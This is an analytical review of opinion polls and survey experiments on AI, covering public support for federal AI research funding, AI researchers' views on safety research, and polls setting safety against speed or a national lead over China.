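Opposition to federal funding was much lower in the Wisconsin survey, at 32.2 percent. Part of the gap may come from the 21.3 percent who neither agreed nor disagreed, since a question without a middle option pushes such people to one side. But even if all of them had been opposed, the total would have reached only 53.5 percent. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the different samples, the fifteen months between the polls, or the other poll's wording, which mentioned "taxpayer money" and a large number.

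Data for Progress then told voters that advocates wanted Congress to require safety guidelines from AI companies before it funded AI research. Given a choice between funding the research regardless and withholding the money until the guidelines were in place, 73 percent chose to withhold it, including at least 71 percent each of Democrats, Republicans and independents. Some of them surely wanted consumer protection laws first, as Fairclough's headline has it, but voters had no option to refuse the money altogether. If everyone who had opposed the $32 billion also chose to wait, they would make up 60 of the 73 points, and only 13 percent of voters would be people who had not opposed the spending before the guidelines came up. Data for Progress did not ask whether the 60 percent would support the spending once the laws had passed.

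After another passage about AI companies lobbying members of Congress, including Schumer, the pollsters repeated the $32 billion question. Opposition rose by 8 points overall, and by 10 among independents, 7 among Republicans and 5 among Democrats, so the increase wasn't simply Republicans reacting to a Democratic leader's name. Sixty percent of voters also said that learning about a company's lobbying lowers their trust in legislation aimed at its industry.

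The 8 points may still overstate the effect of the lobbying. Before answering again, respondents had read the advocates' case for holding the money back, and Fairclough mentions no passage arguing for spending it. They were also answering the same question for the second time in a few minutes, which makes the pollster's aim fairly obvious. A split-ballot design, with the lobbying passage shown to only half the sample, would have avoided most of these problems.

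### Dislike of AI or dislike of subsidies

Low support for public funding has two obvious explanations. People may dislike AI and want less of it, or they may accept the research but resent paying for it when some of the world's richest companies are involved. The difference matters when inferring views on capability spending, because people who dislike AI would presumably want companies to spend less on capability too, while people who dislike subsidies may not mind how much companies spend of their own money.

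The same people rated all three Wisconsin statements, which allows a rough test of how much dislike of AI explains opposition to federal funding. Opposition to federal funding is 12.7 percentage points higher than opposition to the research itself, so dislike of AI is not the whole explanation. If everyone who opposes the research also opposes federal funding for it, dislike of AI accounts for about three-fifths of the opposition to federal funding.

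The same data fit the subsidy explanation poorly. People who object only to taxpayers paying should support industry funding, but support for it was 9 points lower than support for the research. Some respondents evidently distrust research that companies pay for. Others may have no view on who should pay, since the share who neither agreed nor disagreed was about 4 points higher for industry funding than for the research.

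Party differences suggest that views on government spending play a part. Eom and colleagues found that similar shares of Democrats (85 percent), Republicans (84 percent) and independents (87 percent) thought AI at least somewhat risky for society. Yet in the Data for Progress poll, 66 percent of Republicans opposed the $32 billion, compared with 54 percent of Democrats. The 12-point gap therefore probably comes from attitudes toward federal spending, or toward a plan that voters associated with Schumer.

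A general reluctance to fund science seems an unlikely cause. Research!America, an alliance that campaigns for research funding, commissioned a poll of 1,007 adults in January 2026. Its main finding was that Americans want Congress to invest more in science (Albany CEO, *National Survey Shows Americans Want Congress to Invest More in Science*, 2026). In the same poll, 49 percent saw AI more as a risk than as a potential improvement in their lives, up from 33 percent in 2020. Many Americans may want more public science while being wary of AI, though the alliance has an interest in showing support for science funding.

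Just Capital's surveys offer some indirect support for the subsidy explanation. In April 2026, 72 percent of the public said AI benefits shareholders, and only 32 percent said it benefits workers. In the first wave, in October 2025, majorities of the public backed every government policy on a list that included taxes on AI use and AI profits, even if the policies slowed innovation or raised costs. People who want to tax AI profits are unlikely to want to increase them with public money, but Just Capital didn't ask about that.

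The AI Policy Institute's poll used the word "subsidies", and only 25 percent of respondents preferred the option that included them. But that option also included limiting regulation, and the alternative was a set of restrictions on China, so the result is weak evidence of attitudes toward subsidies alone.

Opposition to federal funding of AI research seems to be a mixture of dislike of AI and objection to the government paying, with dislike of AI the larger part. About a fifth of adults oppose AI research whoever pays for it, and roughly another eighth object when the federal government pays. It is unknown how many of that eighth are thinking of rich companies, because the Wisconsin statements don't name a recipient and respondents may have pictured university laboratories.

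People would probably answer differently if a poll question named who would receive the money for AI research. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) drew on a 2018 survey in which 2,000 American adults rated their trust in various organizations to handle AI in the public interest, from 0 to 3. The US military scored 1.56, among the highest ratings, and Facebook scored lowest among American technology companies. Those ratings are old, but a pollster could easily test the effect of naming a recipient by proposing the same sum for universities, the military or AI companies and showing each version to a random third of the sample.

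### What "AI research" leaves unclear

The polls on public funding don't specify whether the research would make AI safer or more capable. Most people would probably take "research and development of AI" in the Data for Progress poll to mean building better AI, so the 60 percent is the closest measure of public opinion on government spending on capability. The Wisconsin phrase, "research that involves artificial intelligence", is much broader. Before answering, respondents read a description of AI that gave self-driving cars, face recognition in photo apps and music recommendations as examples, and also mentioned medical research, the military and law enforcement. The phrase would cover a grant to a cancer scientist who uses AI to read scans, which is neither safety spending nor capability spending.

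People seem to read the phrase in different ways. In the Wisconsin survey, 26.5 percent agreed that creating AI is wrong regardless of the potential benefits, but only 19.5 percent opposed research that involves it. So at least 7 percent of respondents agreed that creating AI is wrong but didn't oppose the research. Some of them may have been thinking of medicine or of research into AI's dangers. Others may tend to agree with any statement they are shown, a well-known habit among survey respondents that would also inflate the 61.2 percent.

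The AI Policy Institute's questions come closest to measuring support for public spending on safety. Although 56 percent supported a legal basis for the AI Safety Institute and 60 percent opposed $32 billion for AI development, these results don't show that Americans want their taxes to pay for safety rather than capability. Giving an agency a legal basis isn't the same as giving it money, and the question about the agency mentioned no cost and included no argument against it. The proposed foundation would have used private money, so it would have cost taxpayers nothing.

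Democrats were 15 points more likely than Republicans to support a legal basis for the Safety Institute, but only 8 points more likely to support the foundation. Some Republicans may be wary of the federal government rather than of safety work, but with a few hundred people in each party, the difference between the two gaps could be chance.

A fair comparison would put the same question to two halves of a sample and change only the purpose of the research. One half could be asked, "Would you support or oppose spending $5 billion of taxpayer money a year on research to make AI systems safe?" and the other half could be asked the same question ending in "able to do more". Any dislike of taxes, of the government or of large numbers would affect both halves equally, so the difference between their answers would come from the purpose of the research. Eom and colleagues asked respondents to pick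 the five principles that should guide AI research, and safety was among the favourites, along with transparency and accountability, but respondents could pick a principle without agreeing to spend any money on it.

### What companies should spend on safety

Of these pollsters, only Just Capital asked people for a share of a budget. In its first wave, about half of the public wanted companies to spend more than 5 percent of their AI investment on safety, according to Newsio's *AI's potential excites executives and investors but general public remains skeptical* (2025). In two later waves, 59 percent did.

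The apparent rise can't be trusted, because Just Capital had by then stopped surveying all adults. The January 2026 figure for all adults would be about 42 percent if none of the 28 percent it screened out wanted companies to spend more than 5 percent, and about 70 percent if all of them did. Support may therefore have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

The threshold isn't clear either. Just Capital's first report gives the public's preference as "more than 5%" in one place and "5% or more" in another, and the difference matters because many people would choose a round number like 5 percent. Corporate leaders mostly planned to spend between 1 and 5 percent. Just Capital also says on its website that 5 percent of AI spending represents "hundreds of billions" of dollars. But AI investment would have to total $2 trillion for 5 percent to reach even $100 billion, and the later version of the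 question excludes infrastructure such as data centres.

Respondents may also have had a different kind of safety in mind. To illustrate the result, Just Capital quotes the head of technology at a medical device company, who describes rising "safety investment" and gives the example of securing confidential design documents that a firm feeds into an AI system. This counts as safety spending because it reduces a risk of AI, but it has little to do with interpretability research or tests for dangerous abilities. A member of the public who wants more than 5 percent for safety may likewise be thinking of data security, such as preventing leaks of medical records.

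### What AI researchers want

Unlike the public, AI researchers have been asked directly about safety research several times. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. In autumn 2023, they asked 1,329 of them whether society should give AI safety research more or less priority than it does now. Of these, 70 percent wanted more. The survey defined safety research as work "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks" rather than at improving what AI systems can do.

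The survey also included a small split-ballot experiment. Some respondents saw a list of examples that included measuring and reducing bias in AI models, and others saw the list without it. The two groups gave nearly the same answers. This suggests that including fairness work doesn't change how much researchers care about the total, which is relevant to budget proposals that combine safety with ethics, such as Bengio and colleagues' call for one-third. Whether the public would react the same way is unknown.

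Zhang and colleagues asked a similar question in 2019, and 68 percent of respondents wanted more priority for AI safety, up from just under half in a 2016 survey that defined AI safety differently. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the newest wave of the survey that Grace and colleagues ran in 2023, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that wave's result on safety research.

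| Survey | When researchers answered | Response rate | Respondents | Want more priority for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | September to October 2019 | 17% | 524 | 68% |
| Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | 15% | 1,329 on this question | 70% |
| Newest wave, from Portfolio | December 2024 | 10% | 1,580 in all | 72% |

The share has barely moved in five years, and a two-point difference could easily be chance. Meanwhile, the response rate fell from 17 to 10 percent. If researchers who worry about AI are more likely to answer a long survey about its future, a falling response rate could hide a decline in concern or produce a small rise in the share. The newest answers were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio, the survey probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish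 less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list. These people are closest to the decisions about how to divide computing power.

In the 2023 survey, 70 percent of researchers wanted safety research to get "more priority," but they were not asked what should get less, or whether they also wanted more capability research. In another part of the survey, Grace and colleagues described the alignment problem, the worry that an advanced AI will do exactly what people ask for rather than what they want. Fifty-four percent called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Many researchers who want more safety research might therefore oppose moving money into it from their own field.

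Wanting more safety research also does not mean wanting slower progress. In December 2024, 72 percent of researchers wanted more safety research. Asked about the next five years, 34 percent of researchers thought faster progress would be best for humanity's future, 29 percent preferred the current pace and 34 percent preferred a slower one. At least 6 percent of researchers, and probably many more, therefore wanted both faster progress and more safety research. A poll that made respondents choose between safety and speed would have hidden that group.

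Zhang and colleagues asked researchers and the public how important it was for companies and governments to make sure that AI systems are safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values. The public rated it as more important than the researchers did, but the ratings don't measure how much either group would spend. Grace and colleagues, however, define safety research by the main purpose of the work and in fairly plain words, so a pollster could put their question to the public almost unchanged, then ask the same thing about research that mainly makes AI systems able to do more.

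## Reading polls that set safety against speed or national lead

Pollsters have asked the public about AI safety and speed far more often than about spending, but campaigners sometimes quote the answers as if they also settled the question of spending. Respondents usually choose between developing AI carefully and developing it fast, or between safety and staying ahead of other countries. In the United States, usually between 60 and 90 percent choose safety. In a 2024 British poll, respondents split almost evenly.

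The pollsters and their sponsors have different interests. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a survey that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with US technological competition with other countries. The AI Policy Institute advocates "a more cautious path" for AI, according to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports the British poll, which came from Public First, a consultancy, and the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that promotes data-driven innovation.

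The polling firm Change Research has asked American voters about the trade-off twice. Its *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* reports the 2025 survey, and *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports the later one. Two more polls date from September 2026. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the university's own poll. The figure for one Quinnipiac question comes from an Arabic news report, El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

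In the table, phrases in quotation marks are the pollsters' own wording, and the rest are close paraphrases.

| Poll | Who answered | Safety option | Other option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dupont and colleagues: Public First with the Center for Data Innovation, 2024 | Over 2,000 UK adults | Develop AI responsibly, with the possible cost of "slowing down and letting other countries like China take the lead" | Stay at the frontier and develop AI rapidly, so that the UK has the world's most powerful systems | 43% to 39% |
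| TIME: AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | 1,040 Americans | "Taking a careful controlled approach" that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries | Moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans choose safety |
| Change Research, March 2025 | 2,299 registered US voters | Strict rules "to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation" | Fewer rules, to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if AI risk rises | 62% to 20% |
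| Vigers and Lall: Gallup with the Special Competitive Studies Project, 2025 | US adults | Maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that means reducing the rules | 80% to 9% |
| Swartz: Change Research, April 2026 | 2,702 registered US voters | Stricter rules, even if China may take the lead | Protecting the American lead | Majority for stricter rules |
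| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters | Focus on safety review | Focus on AI opportunity | 69% to 19% |
| The Straits Times: Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | 1,277 US adults | Ensure that AI is developed safely and responsibly | Stay ahead of the rest of the world | 73% to 23% |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | US adults | Require companies to meet independent safety standards, even if AI development slows | Oppose this | 86% to 9% |
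| El Balad: Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | US adults | Put safety first | Put staying ahead in innovation first | 81% choose safety |

### Why the figures differ

Some of the spread comes from people who took no side. They made up 18 percent of respondents in Change Research's 2025 poll and 4 percent in the Reuters/Ipsos poll. Among people who picked an option, safety got 76 percent in both polls, 78 percent on the AI Policy Institute's question about safety review, and about 90 percent on Gallup's question and on Quinnipiac's question about independent standards. Most of the American results therefore fall into two clusters when the undecided are left out, although leaving them out is a bad way to report a poll.

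The clusters probably differ because the polls offered different alternatives to safety. Change Research, Reuters/Ipsos and the AI Policy Institute set safety against something attractive, such as innovation or staying ahead of the world. Gallup's alternative was to develop AI as quickly as possible while cutting safety rules, which few people would defend. Gallup's safety option was also mild, because respondents only had to agree to "maintain" rules and weren't asked which ones. Quinnipiac offered no competing goal and asked only whether respondents supported or opposed the standards.

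The British question put safety at a greater disadvantage than Gallup's did. Its responsible option came with a drawback, slowing down and letting China lead, while its fast option promised the most powerful systems in the world with no drawback. Gallup's question gave a drawback for each option. When Public First showed people arguments for both positions, they found the two sets about equally persuasive.

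The wording of the questions is the likeliest cause of the difference between the British and American results. Britons do not appear to care less about safety than Americans do, because in the only study that put identical questions to both, a seven-country experiment that Lundgren and Tallberg ran in December 2025, safety mattered more to British respondents than to American ones. The date of the polling doesn't explain much either, unless opinion in Britain was very different from opinion in America, where three-quarters of both parties chose the careful approach in the same summer.

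The margin in Britain is also small enough to be chance. In a random sample of 2,000 people, a lead of about 4 points is the smallest distinguishable from a tie, and weighting raises that threshold. Bhatti, in *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI*, treats the result as a near tie, with "a similar level of support" for staying at the frontier. That is a fair reading, although a safety campaigner could say just as truthfully that responsibility came first. One comment among the British answers reads "The United States needs to be the #1 leader in AI", so a few American replies seem to have been included by mistake.

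In the American polls, a sponsor's wishes don't predict the result. The Special Competitive Studies Project works on competition, but its poll has one of the largest majorities for safety. The AI Policy Institute favours caution, but its 69 percent is lower than the 73 percent from Reuters/Ipsos. Sponsors may have more influence over which questions get asked and which results go in the headline.

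*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a September 2026 Politico poll of Americans in which 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents were nevertheless also split almost evenly over whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. Both this poll and the British one set safety against keeping up with other countries. Change Research posed a similar trade-off for stricter rules in April 2026 and still found majority support, but Swartz doesn't say how large the majority was. Support for safety therefore seems to fall when a question says it could mean losing the lead, in some polls to about half.

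### Wanting the lead as well

Most people who choose safety also want their country to be ahead. In Gallup's survey, 79 percent of Americans said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80 percent wanted to keep the safety rules even if that meant developing AI more slowly, so at least 59 percent must have said both. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81 percent gave safety priority over staying ahead and, according to El Balad, 69 percent thought it important to keep competing with China, so at least half must have said both.

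Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults. In it, 43 percent called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and another 34 percent called it somewhat important, for a total of 77 percent. The 43 percent is much lower than Gallup's 79 percent, but if Gallup's figure includes people with a mild preference, the two surveys agree closely.

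RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) shows the same gap between mild and strong answers. In spring 2025, the research institute asked 2,000 Americans to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 to 10, where 10 meant critical to the national interest. Seventy-two percent gave at least a 6, but only 37 percent gave a 10, the only answer that clearly means "crucial". About 57 percent gave an 8 or more, so the title has some basis, but it is stronger than most of the answers.

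RAND concluded that the public thinks winning the AI race should be a top national priority. It asked about the importance of American leadership and the prospect of Chinese leadership but not about safety, so respondents didn't have to weigh the lead against anything. A poll that asked only about safety would get equally strong agreement, and neither result would show which one people would give up for the other.

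The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, asked about several goals in the same poll without making people choose between them. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said that about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. More people rated safety as highly important than the national lead, even though they could give both that rating, so it is unlikely that forced choices created the preference for safety.

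None of this shows whether people think that pursuing one goal means giving up some of the other. Some evidently don't. One British respondent wanted the country at the frontier because it would then be "able to deal with any threats", and so saw the lead as a kind of safety. The most direct test would be to ask whether stricter safety rules would make the country fall behind, help it stay ahead or make no difference, and then compare the three groups' answers to the forced-choice question.

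Questions about losing the lead also assume that the United States has one. Pew found that 12 percent of Americans thought the United States was more advanced than China in AI, 36 percent thought China was ahead, 18 percent thought the two were level and 33 percent weren't sure. Someone who believes China is already ahead may see little loss in "ceding the lead" or may feel that catching up is urgent, and a single percentage for safety doesn't show either reaction.

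### Party differences

Republicans and Democrats disagree much more about the national lead in AI than about safety. In Pew's survey, 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats called American leadership extremely or very important. Change Research found a larger gap in March 2025, when 80 percent of Republicans, 61 percent of independents and 53 percent of Democrats thought trying to keep the lead over China was worthwhile. In Gallup's poll, 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans favored keeping the safety rules, a gap of 9 points. The AI Policy Institute found a 5-point gap on mandatory standards in June 2026.

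The parties should therefore split most when a question sets safety against the national lead. The limited evidence fits this. In Change Research's April 2026 poll, Republicans were the most opposed to regulation, although more of them wanted it than didn't, even though the question mentioned China. Goddard's summary describes Trump's voters as especially keen to keep the lead.

The AI Policy Institute's June 2024 poll is an apparent exception, since the parties gave identical answers even though the fast option was to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the careful option was about keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so voters worried about rival countries could choose caution for that reason. Pollsters can apparently widen or narrow the party gap on this subject by choosing which option gets the national security argument.

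Democrats and Republicans also differ on the pace of AI development. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans said it was too fast. Republicans will probably support safety less when a question describes it as "slowing down" than when it describes it as testing, even if both would lead to the same policy.

### The seven-country experiment

Lundgren and Tallberg used a conjoint experiment to measure how much weight people give to safety alongside a proposal's other features. The survey company Dynata recruited 14,239 adults from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, at least 2,000 from each. Quotas for age, gender and education made each sample resemble the country's population. Respondents considered the use of AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, after reading a short passage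 on the possible benefits and risks of each.

They then compared three pairs of proposed regulations for each use, nine pairs in all. Every proposal had three features, and a computer picked one of two versions of each at random:

| Feature | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulation would strengthen | People's safety against AI harms | Technological innovation in AI |
| Who would develop it | Government authorities | Technology firms |
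| Where it would apply | National level | International level |

Respondents chose the proposal they preferred in each pair and also rated both from 1 to 7. Changing a proposal's purpose from innovation to safety raised its chance of being chosen by 12.5 percentage points on average. Giving the job to government instead of firms raised it by 2.9 points, as did making the rules international instead of national. The safety effect was similar for all three uses, at 12.1 points in the workplace, 11.8 in policing and 13.7 in warfare.

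These effects look smaller than they are because in 43 percent of the pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose couldn't decide the choice. Proposals with a safety purpose won 56.25 percent of the time overall and exactly half the time in those pairs. They must therefore have won about 61 percent of the time in the other 57 percent of pairs, where one proposal was for safety and the other for innovation. The last column of the next table gives the corrected figure for each country.

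| Country | Effect of a safety purpose, in points | Safety's approximate share when purposes differed |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 69% |
| Germany | 21.0 | 68% |
| United States | 16.8 | 65% |
| South Africa | 14.2 | 62% |
| Brazil | 9.3 | 58% |
| India | 3.0 | 53% |
| China | 1.3 | 51% |

Lundgren and Tallberg write that citizens in all seven countries prefer safety, but the evidence for this is weaker in China and India. They acknowledge that the Chinese effect could be due to chance, and the Indian effect, with a standard error of 1.6 points, also falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both effects pass the threshold without the survey weights, which matter a great deal in India, where a few people with little education each count as much as 17 average respondents. Even if the effects are real, 51 or 53 percent is close to an even split. Lundgren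 and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may put more weight on growth driven by technology.

Views on who should regulate also differed by country. Chinese respondents had the strongest preference for government over firms, at 10.5 points, and preferred national rules. Brazilians leaned slightly toward firms. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, while respondents in most other countries preferred international ones.

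In the experiment, Americans chose safety about 65 percent of the time, well below the 76 percent or more in ordinary polls once the undecided are left out. The experiment had no "unsure" option, so people without a view had to pick something. Respondents also had two other features to consider, and both proposals were forms of regulation, so nobody had to choose safety just to avoid having no rules.

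Many respondents also chose casually. The proposal listed first won 55.8 percent of the time, and about 39 percent of respondents failed a check that asked them to ignore a question about news sources and tick only radio and TikTok. Neither problem creates a false preference for safety, since the order was random and the effect of a safety purpose was slightly larger among people who passed the check. But both suggest that much of the preference is weak. A safety purpose raised a proposal's rating by only 0.22 points on the seven-point scale.

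The preference for safety was stronger among people who thought AI was risky, found its consequences unpredictable or expected it to affect them badly. Left-right ideology made little difference. The preference was 8.5 points weaker among wealthy, highly educated professionals and managers, who tend to influence budgets, than among people with none of those advantages. The experiment didn't test attitudes to the national lead, because it wasn't one of the features, or to spending, because no proposal had a cost.

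### From safety rules to safety money

A campaigner for safety funding can still make a good case from these polls. The American majorities are large and appear in polls whose sponsors have opposite interests, and in four of the nine questions in the table people chose safety after reading that it might slow AI down. Progress in AI is worth a lot of money, so people who would accept less of it are in a sense already offering to give up money for safety. In Gan's model, taking computing power from capability research delays new AI models. Someone who accepts slower development has accepted the main side effect of funding safety that way.

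Quinnipiac's question on pace comes even closer to showing public support for spending on safety. According to El Balad, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until they could evaluate its safety, 47 percent wanted them to slow down, 14 percent wanted to keep the present pace, and 5 percent wanted to speed up. Evaluations need researchers, computing power and time, so the 77 percent of Americans who wanted companies to stop or slow down seem to want something that costs money. *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (WSHU, 2026) reports that in the same university's polling, nearly three-quarters of voters said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supports stricter guardrails.

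The weak point in this case is the assumption that people see slower progress as a sacrifice. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 percent said that slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13 percent said it would be bad. In the AP-NORC poll, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast. For these people, "even if it slows down AI development" may be a reason to choose safety, although the clause was meant to make that choice harder. A split-ballot experiment could test this by leaving the clause out for half the sample. If support for safety is no higher without the clause, that would mean most people didn't see slower development as a sacrifice.

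When safety means giving up something people value, such as a lead over China, the majority for safety shrinks or disappears in at least two polls. People also value low taxes. None of the polls in the table names a sum, and nobody knows what respondents think safety costs. Many may assume it costs very little, because they think of rules as something the government writes and companies obey. If so, they could support strict rules and be surprised by a bill of several billion dollars a year.

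Respondents who favor safety may also expect companies, rather than taxpayers, to pay for it. Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Gallup's survey, 72 percent wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, compared with 37 percent who wanted each company to do it. Someone with those views could want companies to pay for outside testing and oppose giving them any public money for safety research.

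AI safety competes with hospitals and schools for public funding, and few voters rank AI that high. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. The title is a little unfair, since a voter can care about extinction and still be more concerned about paying rent. Even so, people who favor AI safety in a poll may not favor funding it over other public services.

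These results suggest that most Americans would approve if a government or company proposed moving some money from capability to safety, as long as they weren't told of any other drawback. The percentages in the table can't be used to work out how much money they would move.

### Reading "80 percent want safety first"

A headline such as "safety first" usually leaves out one of the two options in the poll question, and an accurate summary includes both. Gallup's result, for example, is that 80 percent of Americans would rather keep rules for AI safety and data security than speed up AI by reducing them. Support for safety depends heavily on whether the other option was no rules, a faster economy or losing to China, and a reader can't tell which from the headline.

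Gallup's question, like any forced choice, doesn't measure how much of a budget people would give to safety. If pollsters asked different questions, a result of 80% in one poll and 73% in another doesn't mean that support for safety has fallen.

The claim is also wrong if it implies that the public has turned against progress. In the same survey, 79 percent wanted American AI to be more advanced than other countries' AI, so the 80 percent who want safety first and the 79 percent who want America ahead are largely the same people. Advocates on either side can accurately quote one figure and leave out the other.

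A pollster could test how well Gallup's result reflects views on spending by asking Gallup's question and then asking the same people to divide $100 between safety and capability. If those who chose to keep the rules gave far more to safety than those who chose speed, the many existing forced-choice polls could serve as rough evidence of views on spending. If the two groups gave similar amounts, the polls would be evidence only of views on rules.

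## Testing how threat and news attention change the answers

Answers to a poll on AI spending taken just after an alarming news story may reflect the story as much as any settled preference. People should want more money for safety after reading that AI systems could harm them, and more for capability after reading that a rival country is pulling ahead. Researchers have tested both kinds of message, but they have mostly measured changes in what people believe or fear, not in how they would spend money.

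### Fearing AI and thinking about it

How dangerous people think AI is (perceived threat) can differ greatly from how much they think about it (salience). In summer 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next hundred years. An estimated 9 percent of the British public would name AI, compared with 58 percent for climate change and 42 percent for nuclear and similar weapons. When YouGov offered a list of possible causes in 2023, about 17 percent picked AI.

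The list probably mattered, because YouGov's respondents seem to have picked only two causes each on average, which should have lowered the figure for AI. Rethink Priorities guesses that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may think of it but worry about looking silly. If people don't think of AI until prompted, a survey question about its dangers creates some of the concern it records.

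Many people say they are concerned about AI when asked. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Roser, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, 2026). Yet in a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five Western countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). Someone who fears AI but seldom thinks about it might give safety $60 of every $100 in an AI budget without caring whether politicians agree.

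Fear of AI may also increase support for some uses of it. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to support regulating it. But *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of 9,000 people in nine countries, found that those who saw more risk in AI were also more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Perhaps people who think AI is dangerous also think it is powerful, and want their own army to have it. Both findings are correlations, so they can't show that frightening someone about AI would change their view of regulation or military use.

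### Messages about an arms race with China

In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested several messages about China in their survey of 2,000 American adults, which also produced the trust ratings for the military and Facebook. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes the experiment, and GovAI's *Appendix B* gives the full wording and answers. Every respondent first read that an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for uses such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. A control group read nothing more. Each of the others read one of three further messages, assigned at random:

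- **Nationalism:** Some military and technology leaders want the government to invest much more in AI research to stay ahead of China. A leaked official memo warns that China has assembled the basic components for winning the race.
- **War risks:** In their rush to stay ahead, both countries may deploy military AI that they don't fully understand or can't control, with catastrophic accidents that could involve nuclear weapons. Elon Musk warns that competition for AI superiority is the most likely cause of a third world war.
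- **Common humanity:** The same warning about accidents, followed by Stephen Hawking's view that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization but that, with proper management, researchers could create AI for the good of the world.

Respondents then rated two statements on a scale from strongly disagree (−2) to strongly agree (2). The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The table covers the first statement. Its average scores were calculated from the published percentages and leave out people who answered "I don't know", who made up 12 to 14 percent of each group.

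| Message | Respondents | Agree | Disagree | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 510 | 49.4% | 13.8% | 0.62 |
| Nationalism | 505 | 47.8% | 17.0% | 0.54 |
| War risks | 493 | 46.1% | 19.8% | 0.43 |
| Common humanity | 492 | 49.7% | 12.9% | 0.61 |

GovAI states that the war-risks message cut agreement by 27 percent and that the other messages did little. The share who agreed fell by only about 3 percentage points, while the share who disagreed rose by 6. The 27 percent is presumably the fall in the average score relative to the control group's, as the scores in the table give a similar figure, about 30 percent. The average fell by 0.19 on a scale from −2 to 2, about a twentieth of the range, but this looks large as a percentage because the control group's average was close to zero.

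Even this small effect may be partly due to chance. By a rough calculation, the drop is 2.4 standard errors, above the usual threshold of 1.96. But Zhang and Dafoe tested three messages on two statements, and a cautious threshold for six comparisons is about 2.6. Oddly, the common-humanity message had no effect, though it carried the same warning about accidents. Musk's quotation may be more frightening than Hawking's, Hawking's hopeful ending may have cancelled out the warning, or the difference may be noise.

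The nationalism message should have raised support for investment, but support was slightly lower than in the control group. One likely reason is that the control group had also read that China was investing billions in an arms race, so the experiment did not compare people who had the rival in mind with people who did not. Respondents may also have learned little from the message, because many already believed China was strong in AI. In another part of the survey, 53 percent of those asked about China rated its AI research as above average or the best in the world, while 46 percent of those asked about the United States said the same of American research. A test today would have the same problem, since Pew Research Center found that far more Americans think China is ahead in AI than think the United States is.

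Reading about the risk of war didn't noticeably raise support for cooperation with China, which was 50.3 percent among people who read the message and 48.5 percent in the control group. Most respondents also didn't see cooperation and military capability as alternatives. According to GovAI's *Appendix C*, the correlation between the two answers was −0.05 overall and only −0.12 among those who read the war message. The statement on cooperation included common safety standards, so the experiment gives some evidence that fear of an arms race lowers support for military capability without raising support for safety measures.

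### Messages about harm from AI

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments on how news about AI's dangers affects opinion, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In 2024, they recruited 10,800 participants through Prolific, all Americans except in one experiment, which also included Britons. Participants saw five headlines with short summaries about AI causing a catastrophe, about its present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines.

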